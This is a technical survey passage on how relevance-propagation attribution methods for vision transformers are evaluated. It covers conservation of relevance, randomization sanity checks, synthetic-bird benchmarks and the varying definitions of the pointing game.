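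The total relevance that reaches the pixels also depends on training. HiLRP was applied to six ViT-B checkpoints to explain the similarity between each network's outputs for a photograph and its mirror image, a score that needs no class labels. These are the fractions of that score that reached the pixels, averaged over 30 images.

| Pretraining | Fraction reaching the pixels |
|---|---|
| Supervised (class labels) | 0.57 |
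| DINO (no labels) | 0.51 |
| CLIP (matching images with captions) | 0.39 |
| DINOv2 with register tokens | 0.29 |
| DINOv2 | 0.27 |
| MAE (reconstructing hidden patches) | 0.07 |

The rules and architecture were the same for every model, except that the DINOv2 models use 14-pixel patches. A low total therefore doesn't necessarily mean the rules are at fault. MAE's output may depend more on constants than on the image, although Nishankar and colleagues did not test this. With any fixed threshold for an acceptable total, one checkpoint of an architecture could pass while another fails.

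### Inflation and loss on EfficientViT

On EfficientViT-B2, the total of 0.35 looks like a moderate loss, but Nishankar and colleagues also write that relevance inflates on this model. Both statements are true because the measurements come from different depths in the network. The first version of their paper tests several values of γ, measuring the total next to the classifier head, near the start of the backward pass.

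| γ | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 8.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With γ at 0.25 throughout EfficientViT-B2, a logit of 10 grows to 43.5 units of relevance near the head, then falls to roughly zero at the pixels. The published total, 0.35 of the logit, comes from lowering γ to 0.05 in the convolutions. The test did not cover that setting, but smaller values of γ inflate relevance more, so the 0.35 is probably what remains after a large gain and a larger loss. Such errors could also cancel exactly and give a total of 1. A total near 1 at the input is therefore weak evidence of conservation unless the totals at intermediate layers are also near 1.

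### Does the Taylor rule lose more than constant attention weights?

Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP's treatment of attention because they found it keeps 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's Taylor rule. They do not name the backbone for these figures. On ViT-B, they report an average pixel error, as a fraction of the logit, of 0.39 for CP-LRP and 0.85 for the Taylor rule. If both errors are shortfalls, about 61% and 15% of the logit reached the pixels, respectively. They conclude that the Taylor rule produces a contrast-enhanced heuristic rather than a decomposition, although its maps localized better on ViT-B. Achtibat and colleagues would attribute the missing relevance to the softmax's bias.

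In the ablation on Swin-B, both rules had an error of 0.019. That error cannot have been measured at the pixels, where HiLRP's total on Swin-B is 0.77. If it was measured near the head, as in the test of γ, the relevance had not yet passed through most of the attention blocks, so the two rules had little chance to differ.

Mehri and colleagues found the opposite ordering. They measured the absolute difference between the logit and the map's total on 100 ImageNet images, so lower values are better.

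| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 29.5 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| EVA2-S | 1,233.1 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| BEiT2-L | 139.4 | 38.2 | 9.0 |
| FlexiViT-L | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| SigLIP-L | 69.0 | 30.4 | 9.3 |
| CLIP-H | 15.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| DeiT3-H | 18.1 | 5.9 | 8.6 |

CP-LRP did worse than AttnLRP on all seven models, and worse than input times gradient, which is not designed to conserve relevance. This is odd because Mehri and colleagues' corrections treat attention and LayerNorm in the same way as CP-LRP and have zero error once the total includes the biases. Some of CP-LRP's error may therefore be bias relevance. The very large error on EVA2-S may have another cause. EVA2 multiplies two branches together in each layer, and without a rule for that product, its relevance doubles each time. Neither attention rule reliably conserves more in practice, because the result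 depends on the model, on the rules for everything around attention and on whether the total includes the biases.

### Many maps with the same total

A map can add up exactly to the logit and still be wrong. With 196 patches, conservation is one equation with 196 unknowns. Giving every patch 1/196 of the logit satisfies it, and so does giving the whole logit to the top left patch. LRP also requires the total to be right at every layer, but spreading the relevance evenly at each layer could satisfy that too. Rescaling can also correct any nonzero total. For example, dividing HiLRP's EfficientViT-B1 maps by 0.13 would make them add up to the logit on average without changing which pixels stand out.

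Achtibat and colleagues accept this, treating conservation as defining the set of possible solutions and adding that a faithful decomposition should also approximate the original function as closely as possible. Further requirements narrow the choice. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods tend to produce similar attributions when they satisfy the usual axioms, which include linearity, a fixed total, and zero attribution for any feature that has no effect on the output.

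### Comparison with leave-one-out

Removing a feature and measuring how much the output changes shows more directly what that feature contributes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this leave-one-out score as a benchmark for LRP. The paper's first objection is that AttnLRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

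One example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24. If a network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, relevance propagation splits the 24 equally between that product and x₃, then splits the product's 12 equally between x₁ and x₂. The inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If the network first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both maps conserve the total of 24, but x₃ ranks highest in the first and x₁ in the second.

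The same thing can happen in linear attention, where (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and trained them on small images of handwritten digits. The correlation between the two versions' AttnLRP maps was 0.79, when it should have been 1. Holding the queries and keys constant would avoid the problem, because the output is then linear in the values whichever product is computed first. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two products, so they can't simply be reordered.

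The second objection from You and colleagues is that when all the scores are equal, LRP credits inputs that contributed nothing, because the softmax still returns positive weights. This applies more to older rules than to AttnLRP's, which gives no relevance to a score of zero. Their other point does apply to AttnLRP, whose rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current scores. Removing a token can be a large change whose effect the slope does not predict.

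They tested this on BERT, a language model, with two collections of film reviews. On the short texts of SST, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP had 0.22. On the longer reviews of IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching individual layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP helped most in the middle and later layers. Apart from those on the small digit networks, these experiments provide no direct evidence about vision transformers.

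Leave-one-out is also a questionable benchmark for a method that conserves relevance. In the product example, removing any one input reduces y from 24 to 0, so every input scores 24 and the scores add up to 72 instead of 24. With redundant evidence, the scores can be too small. If either of two words is enough to make a review positive, removing one of them changes nothing. You et al. found evidence of this problem in another of their tests, where they removed many words at a time, in order of importance, and scored how well each method had separated relevant words from irrelevant ones. On IMDB, leave-one-out scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. Low agreement with leave-one-out therefore shows that LRP measures something different, but doesn't show that LRP is wrong.

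### An impossibility theorem and whether it covers LRP

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some well-known attribution methods cannot reliably predict how a model responds to a change in its input. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method Φ is complete if its attributions satisfy

Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

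where X comes from a chosen baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, meets both conditions. So does SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

The theorem limits how well such attributions can show whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. It concerns the worst case over all models that do one or the other. If a test based on these attributions recognizes rising models with a probability of at least 0.9, then for some falling models it is right with a probability of at most 0.1, which is no better than flipping a biased coin. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear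 functions, which neural networks can represent.

In an example with one feature, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A is f(x) = 2x. Model B is f(x) = 4x up to x = 2/3 and f(x) = 4 − 2x above that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 1, so every complete method assigns the feature an attribution of 2 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

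The theorem does not directly cover LRP, because LRP has no baseline, its pixel totals do not generally equal the logit, and its maps depend on how a network computes a function, not only on the function. In this example, the basic rule does give the two models different results. Model B can be built from two neurons as 4 relu(x) − 6 relu(x − 2/3), where relu sets negative values to zero. The basic rule gives x a relevance of −2 and the second neuron's bias +4, while in model A it gives x +2. The signs match the slopes only because the bias's share is left on the bias. Moving that share to x, so that the input's relevance equals the logit, would give x +2 in both models.

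The gamma rule removes this advantage. With γ = 0.25, x gets about +0.48 in model B and the bias gets 1.52. The total is still 2, but the sign of x's relevance no longer matches the effect of a small increase in x. So although the theorem does not strictly apply to LRP, LRP still does not reliably predict the effect of changes in general.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks. On tabular data, Integrated Gradients and SHAP predicted the effect of changing one feature about as well as guessing, and simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods they tried did about as well as guessing. To learn how a change affects the output, they recommend changing the input repeatedly and recording the output. Such a test would be better than any map's total for checking whether a classifier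 relies on a watermark.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated and equally good models can rely on different ones, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This limit does not depend on totals. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the result is relevant to comparisons between checkpoints.

### The case for conservation

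Supporters of conservation can accept most of this, because they use conservation mainly to find faulty rules. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali and colleagues traced gradient methods' unreliable explanations to attention heads and LayerNorm, and they report that rules designed to conserve relevance gave better explanations on a broad range of models. Bakish and colleagues treat violations of conservation as a sign that earlier methods had left out position. In both cases, the wrong total showed which part of the network needed a better rule.

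Mehri and colleagues make a stronger claim, that an explanation must be complete to be faithful because otherwise some of the output remains unexplained. Their results give more support to the propagation rules than to conserving total relevance. They covered image patches in order of relevance and scored how much the predictions worsened, with higher scores for better maps. On DeiT3-H, CP-LRP had a larger conservation error than AttnLRP but scored higher, at 56.3 compared with 40.7. Integrated Gradients had a smaller average conservation error than either, at 6.2, but averaged only 32.1 on the patch test, where a random order scored 25.4.

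The paper's best method sums maps from every layer, so the total does not equal the logit, even with corrected gradients. It scored 71.7 on EVA2-S. Completeness requires the bias terms, but leaving them out lowered the score only to 71.5, while removing the LayerNorm correction lowered it to 49.9.

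## Experiments with a known answer: randomized weights and planted evidence

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph, so some experiments create cases where at least one property of the correct map is known. For example, the map should change if random numbers replace a network's trained weights. If the experimenter draws a bird and then removes its beak, the change in the class score shows how much the beak mattered.

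### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the weight test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that an edge detector, which involves no trained network at all, produces images that look much like some published heatmaps. Their main procedure, cascading randomization, starts at the output layer and randomizes one layer after another until no trained weights remain. After each step they recompute the map and compare it with the original. In a second version they randomize a single layer and leave the others intact. They used four measures of similarity:

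- the rank correlation of the signed values;
- the rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether evidence is for or against the class;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small regions;
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps.

On convolutional networks, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, hardly changed. For input times gradient on an ImageNet network, the signed correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The absolute correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the input image remained visible, because the pixel values in the product don't depend on the weights.

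The paper did not test LRP separately, but its mixed result for input times gradient also applies to basic LRP in simple networks without biases, where the two methods give the same map.

A companion test trains a network on digit images with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet several methods still produced maps that traced the digit.

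### Why some LRP maps ignore the top layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to LRP in *When Explanations Lie*, using 200 images and three convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They concentrated on rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately, such as α1β0, which passes relevance only along positive contributions. The α1β0 maps stayed almost the same (SSIM close to 1) even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. They also left the network intact and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The maps were again nearly identical, whereas gradient-based methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

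The cause is a property of matrix products. Each layer's rule is a matrix Z that turns the relevance of one layer into the relevance of the layer below, so the map is

R = Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ v

where v is the relevance at the output. Under the α1β0 rule, no entry of any Z is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by v gives

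cγᵀv = (γᵀv) c

The term in brackets is a single number, so the map always has the pattern c. Whatever the top layers put into v can change only the map's overall size and sign.

A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second passes them 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another with all of it on the second. After one layer, the two classes have (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60). After five layers, they have (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), and the map no longer shows which class it explains.

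Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% of its relevance to its counterpart below and −50% to the other neuron, relevance is still conserved, but after five layers the two classes have relevance values of (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5). The maps are easy to tell apart, but they contain the large opposing values that make LRP maps noisy.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect directly by feeding pairs of random relevance vectors into the top of each network and comparing the vectors that reached the bottom. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors did not converge under the basic LRP rule. On VGG-16, they converged less under versions of the separated rule with more negative relevance, but those versions produced noisy maps. Using the basic rule in the top layers and the separated rule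 below restored some sensitivity on VGG-16, though the vectors still converged in the layers that used the separated rule.

These results are for convolutional networks, and the transformer methods differ from α1β0 in ways that affect whether the theorem applies. AttnLRP's gamma rule keeps some negative shares, but as γ grows, these shrink and the rule's matrices approach the non-negative ones in the theorem. A large γ could therefore produce clean maps that ignore the class. The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiplies non-negative matrices, but each contains gradients of the class score, so class information enters at every layer, not only at the top.

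### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that the randomization test and occlusion tests ranked methods in opposite orders on convolutional networks. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly on the randomization test but were clearly better than gradient methods at finding the regions whose blurring lowered the class score.

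Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80, while two unrelated noise patterns give 0.005. Random noise therefore gets an almost perfect score on a test that rewards change, and a noisy gradient map benefits in the same way.

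The other part is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its computation in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger one under random weights, by Binder and colleagues' theorem.

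Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps barely changed. The relevance that passed through the random layer was different, but most of the relevance bypassed that layer through the residual connection. Every vision transformer block has such a connection, so the same caution should apply to randomizing single blocks.

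This reply explains why a faithful map may keep some of its structure. It answers the evidence from Sixt and colleagues less well, because their random-class experiment left all the weights intact and their cosine measure does not favor noisy maps as SSIM does. A map that barely depends on the class explains a class score poorly, even if it predicts well where blurring the image will lower that score.

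Whether a method passes the randomization test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. There, even guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failed test may reflect a particular combination of network, method and task. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests another interpretation, that these maps show the input information a decision used rather than scoring the inputs.

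Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether the weights have any effect on the map, not to rank the methods that pass, which seems right. Passing is also a low standard, because reversing the sign of every value in a correct map would make all the evidence wrong without changing the map's score.

### Randomizing Swin and PVT

In the first version of the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues applied cascading randomization to two hierarchical transformers, using 50 images. They drew the new weights from normal distributions with the same spread as the old ones and always explained the class that the intact network had predicted. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map.

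| Randomized from the output through | Swin-B, absolute | Swin-B, signed | PVT-v2, absolute | PVT-v2, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 0.99 | −0.12 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Stage 3 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.74 | −0.23 |
| Stage 2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Stage 1 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Stage 0 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Patch embedding | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

HiLRP passes the randomization test in the sense that its maps depend on the weights. An absolute correlation of about 0.2 remains after full randomization, probably because HiLRP's last step multiplies by the pixel values. The experiment includes no other method, so it doesn't show whether HiLRP responds more or less to randomization than AttnLRP or a plain gradient would.

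Nishankar and colleagues argue that signed maps should be compared keeping their signs, because absolute values understate how much a signed map depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues had already reported correlations with and without signs and found the same gap for input times gradient, although Nishankar and colleagues say they know of no earlier use of the test that drew this distinction.

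The top row of the table is harder to interpret than they suggest. On Swin-B, randomizing the head barely changes the absolute values, but the average signed correlation is near zero. The signs may be scrambled within each map, or about half of the maps may have kept their pattern but flipped sign as a whole, so that correlations near 1 and −1 averaged out. Sixt and colleagues found such flips with the α1β0 rule, so they compared each new map with both the original and its inverse and used the higher similarity. If whole-map flips explain the HiLRP result, the same method would show almost no change when the head is randomized.

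Another experiment in the same paper makes the second possibility more plausible. Nishankar and colleagues explained both the predicted class and the least likely class for 100 photographs. The two maps had an average correlation of −0.988 on Swin-B and −0.980 on PVT-v2, so one was nearly the negative of the other. On EfficientViT-B2, where the maps are noisier, the correlation was −0.182. Nishankar and colleagues take the reversal as a success, because evidence for a koala ought to be evidence against a class the network has ruled out. But a backward pass close to rank one would also produce one fixed pattern with a variable sign. Images with evidence for different classes in different places could distinguish the two explanations, which photographs with a single main object cannot do. Some versions of the pointing game create such images by joining photographs into a grid.

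Other randomization results for transformers concern maps that don't use LRP. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascading test on HiT, a vision transformer redesigned to produce its own patch-level explanations, and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomization.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the random network as a null hypothesis. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. The paper demonstrates a similar effect using a language model with random weights and 300 film reviews. Some of the model's internal activity correlates with whether a review is positive,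 and a simple classifier trained on that activity does better than guessing.

The paper proposes running the full analysis on randomized copies of the network and reporting how much higher the trained network scores. This is a stricter test than checking whether the maps change. Suppose LRP maps peak on the labelled object in 95% of images with the trained network and in 60% with random copies. Only the 35-point difference can be due to training, even if the random maps look nothing like the trained ones. Randomizing one block would answer the narrower question of where the useful structure arose, and using a partly trained checkpoint would answer when it arose.

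The paper's example involves no images or LRP, and the paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. The more serious problem it raises is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Randomizing the weights cannot distinguish between them, since it may make all of them disappear.

### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Planted evidence allows a stricter test because the experimenter can check where the map places its values. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The experimenter can render the same scene again without the beak and record how far the class score falls. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so removing a beak keeps the image within the training distribution,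 unlike placing a grey square on a photograph.

They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and the transformer identified 98% of the test birds correctly. One of the methods they tried on it was "Chefer LRP", the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. To score a map, they added up its values within each part and asked several questions:

- Completeness combines several checks of whether the map picks out the parts that matter and leaves out those that do not.
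- Part ranking compares the order of the parts in the map with the order of the actual falls in score. The published figure rescales this rank correlation to run from 0 to 1; the table below converts it back, so 0 is chance.
- Class sensitivity uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird shown. The map for each species should put more weight on its own two parts than the other species' map does. Random differences between the maps would score 0.5.

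| Method on ViT-B/16 | Completeness | Part ranking | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.52 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Input times gradient | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Chefer LRP had the best overall score on the transformer. Its class sensitivity of 0.95, measured on images where the evidence for the two species lies in different places, is good evidence that its maps are not the same for every class. Attention rollout was slightly better at ranking the parts, even though it cannot take the class into account, but the gap of 0.04 is smaller than the change of 0.06 that Hesse and colleagues saw for Integrated Gradients after retraining the same transformer.

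Input times gradient, which amounts to LRP without special rules for transformers, ranked the parts no better than chance. This supports the view that transformers need such rules. It does not show that the rules of AttnLRP, CP-LRP or HiLRP are good, because *FunnyBirds* includes none of these methods, and their scores cannot be inferred from those of Chefer LRP.

The reference values also have a weakness, because Hesse and colleagues measure importance by removing one part at a time, which assumes that the network uses each part separately. They acknowledge that a real network may not. Redundant evidence causes the same problem here as in leave-one-out. If the tail and wings are each enough to identify a species, a map that credits both could receive a lower score for describing the network correctly.

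It is also unclear how far the results carry over to photographs. The birds have flat, cartoon-like shading, and all the evidence for their class is in five distinct parts. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these additions and the scores hardly changed. An ImageNet classifier may rely on fur, grass behind the animal, or faint cues spread over the whole image. Chaszczewicz notes more generally that a method may recover a known answer in one dataset but not in another.

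### Questions about scenes and trained shortcuts

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) use a different kind of planted answer in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. CLEVR pairs rendered scenes with questions about their objects. The question determines which objects matter, so two questions about one scene can call for two different maps. An edge detector would give the same map for both. Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods, and some of their conclusions contradict earlier comparisons. Their benchmark centres on a convolutional network with a relation network, a module that compares pairs of locations, so the results provide little evidence about rules for attention or patch merging.

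Researchers can plant evidence in real images by using shortcuts, which are cues that happen to go with the label in the training data, such as a hospital's marking on X-rays of sick patients. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) vary the strength of such associations in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They pair hair colour with gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs with sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans.

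Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks. One is the network under suspicion, one learns the same task from balanced data, and one learns to predict gender or sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and combines the rankings over the whole test set. If the suspect network relies on a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the network trained to predict sex. Any two networks trained on faces may favour the middle of the picture, so OSCAR also calculates partial correlations, which discount what the networks share with the balanced one. For example, if the suspect network's ranking correlates at 0.8 with the sex predictor's and 0.6 with the balanced network's, and those two correlate at 0.5, the partial correlation is

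(0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.72

Achara and colleagues report that the correlations vary with the strength of the association in the training data and are stable across random seeds. When they reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR identified, accuracy improved for the group with the lowest accuracy, which is evidence that at least some of those regions affected the network's predictions.

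OSCAR accepts maps from any attribution method, so its success is better evidence for the whole procedure than for any particular LRP rule. The experimenters control how strongly sex and diagnosis are correlated, but they don't know which pixels of a brain scan reveal a patient's sex, so they have less ground truth than in *FunnyBirds*. To test whether LRP places relevance correctly on a vision transformer, they would need a cue at a known position, such as a small mark added to some scans, and a check that removing the mark changes the prediction.

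## Localization tests and how the pointing game is defined

Few datasets contain planted evidence, but many include boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects. Localization tests use these annotations in place of a known answer and score a map by how well it agrees with them. The simplest is the pointing game, which uses only the map's highest point. HiLRP's headline result is a pointing-game score of 0.97 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.55 for Grad-CAM. The significance of that result depends on details of the test that vary from paper to paper.

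### The original test

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare ways of finding objects in crowded scenes. For each category of object in an image, the experimenter computes a map for that category and finds its highest point. If the point lies on any object of the category, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. Each category gets an accuracy of

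hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the mean of these accuracies over all categories. Suppose a method scores 81 hits on 90 images of dogs and 5 hits on 10 images of cats. Its accuracies are 0.90 and 0.50, so its score is 0.70. Pooling the 100 images would give 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues also extended every object by a margin of 15 pixels, because some maps were only 7 pixels across before enlargement, too coarse to locate a peak precisely. They scaled the images to 224 pixels on the shorter side, so the margin makes small objects considerably easier to hit. A square object 60 pixels wide grows in area from 3,600 pixels to about 7,900.

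The images came from two collections, PASCAL VOC 2007, with boxes around objects of 20 categories, and COCO, with outlines of objects of 80 categories. Large objects make the game trivial, so Zhang and colleagues also reported scores on a "difficult" subset. An image belongs to it if the category's objects cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. (PASCAL separately flags individual objects as "difficult". Facebook's *pointing game*, a software version of the test, skips a category in an image if all of its boxes have that flag, even when scoring the full set.)

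The table gives some of the results as percentages, alongside a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. CNN-S and GoogLeNet are convolutional networks. Excitation Backprop, Zhang and colleagues' method, passes a signal back only along positive weights, much like LRP's α1β0 rule. Its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this category".

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
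|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP on CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| LRP on GoogLeNet | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop on GoogLeNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

On VOC, LRP on CNN-S scored 68%, slightly worse than pointing at the centre every time, so the score would be misleading without that baseline.

### What later versions change

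Papers that report a "pointing game" often depart from this procedure in one or more ways.

- The target may be a box or the object's outline. A box also contains background, and on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlines, it contains a lot. In their 13-method benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues report that the boxes cover 59% of the image on average and the outlines 18%. The HiLRP paper describes its target as the outline, but compares its scores with a random baseline of 0.61, which fits only the boxes.
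- Some versions keep the 15-pixel tolerance and others have none. Even in Facebook's software, the Facebook documentation counts a point exactly 15 pixels away as a hit, while the code counts it as a miss.
- The map may explain the labelled class, as in Zhang and colleagues' version, or the class the network predicts, as in the benchmark. If the label is "dog" and the network predicts "tennis ball", a map that correctly peaks on the ball counts as a miss.
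- The benchmark takes absolute values before scoring, so strong evidence against a class can count as a hit.
- Blurring can move the peak. Zhang and colleagues blurred the LRP and gradient maps, which slightly raised their scores. With their settings on a 224-pixel image, a lone pixel of relevance 10 would lose to nine neighbouring pixels of relevance 4 each.
- Several pixels may tie for the maximum. The code in MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, takes the first one in reading order, so a completely uniform map peaks in the top left corner and usually misses. A program that accepted any of the tied pixels would give the same map a hit on every image.
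- The photographs differ in how large and how central their objects are, and the average may run over categories or, as in the benchmark, over images.

The benchmark computes its scores with Quantus, a toolkit of evaluation measures. Quantus's short definition of the pointing game is a check of whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies within the target object, with no mention of a tolerance. The user supplies the target region, so the same function can run the box test or the outline test, and knowing that a paper used Quantus is not enough to tell which one was run. Nishankar and colleagues reduced each outline to the smallest box around it before scoring.

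The name "pointing game" is also used for different kinds of measurement. InterpretDL's *Model Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* lists a "PointGame" with a threshold of 0.25. The InterpretDL code keeps the pixels above that threshold and computes what share of them lies in the target and what share of the target they cover, without identifying a highest point.

### Scoring more than one point

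A map can have its peak on the object and most of its relevance elsewhere. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, therefore proposed the energy-based pointing game, which measures the share of the map's total value inside the box:

energy = Σ_(p in box) L_p / Σ_(all p) L_p

where L_p is the map's value at pixel p. They noticed that ImageNet objects often fill most of the picture, so they used only images with one box for the class and an object covering at most half the area. They added that outlines would be more accurate than boxes, and the benchmark later used outlines for its energy scores.

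On 500 such images, their own method scored 63.7% and Grad-CAM scored 48.1%, both on a convolutional network. The choice of images may matter a great deal, since *Shap-CAM* (2022) found the two methods nearly tied, at 40.10% and 39.95%, on 2,000 random ImageNet images.

Energy and pointing scores can differ widely for the same maps. In *G-CAME* (2023), a study of object detectors, maps from the random-masking method D-RISE peaked inside the correct box 86% of the time but had only 18.4% of their energy there. Adding a constant to every pixel would produce such a gap, because it leaves the peak in place but moves the energy score towards the box's share of the image. Maps averaged over random masks tend to have a similar background level.

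A compromise is to look at the pixels that together hold a chosen share of the energy. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) scored a variant of LRP this way, on the grounds that the original game is too lenient. Guided Grad-CAM, which produces sharper maps than Grad-CAM, did better when the share was below 67%, and the LRP variant did better at 67% and above, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the chosen share.

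For the grid pointing game, Böhle and colleagues (2021) joined photographs of different classes into a grid and measured the share of positive relevance that fell in the cell showing the class they were explaining. A uniform map scores 1/n² on an n-by-n grid, or 0.25 on a two-by-two grid. Quantus includes a similar test called Focus, which uses mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the target class, so a uniform map scores 0.5.

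A last variant, which the HiLRP paper calls energy excess, subtracts the area of the target from the energy. A uniform map scores zero whatever the size of the object, which makes results from different datasets easier to compare.

### One map under several definitions

A hypothetical relevance map for an image of a swan on a lake has one value for each of 16 patches. The swan's neck runs down the first column of patches, and its body lies along the bottom row.

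| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 (swan) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 (swan) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 (swan) | 2 (swan) | 2 (swan) | 0 |

The smallest box around the swan covers the first three columns of rows 2 to 4. The map's highest value, 5, is on the water between the neck and the body. That patch is inside the box but not on the swan, so the map scores a hit under the box test and a miss under the outline test. With 16-pixel-wide patches and a 15-pixel tolerance, the miss would become a hit, because the centre of the patch is about 8 pixels from the swan.

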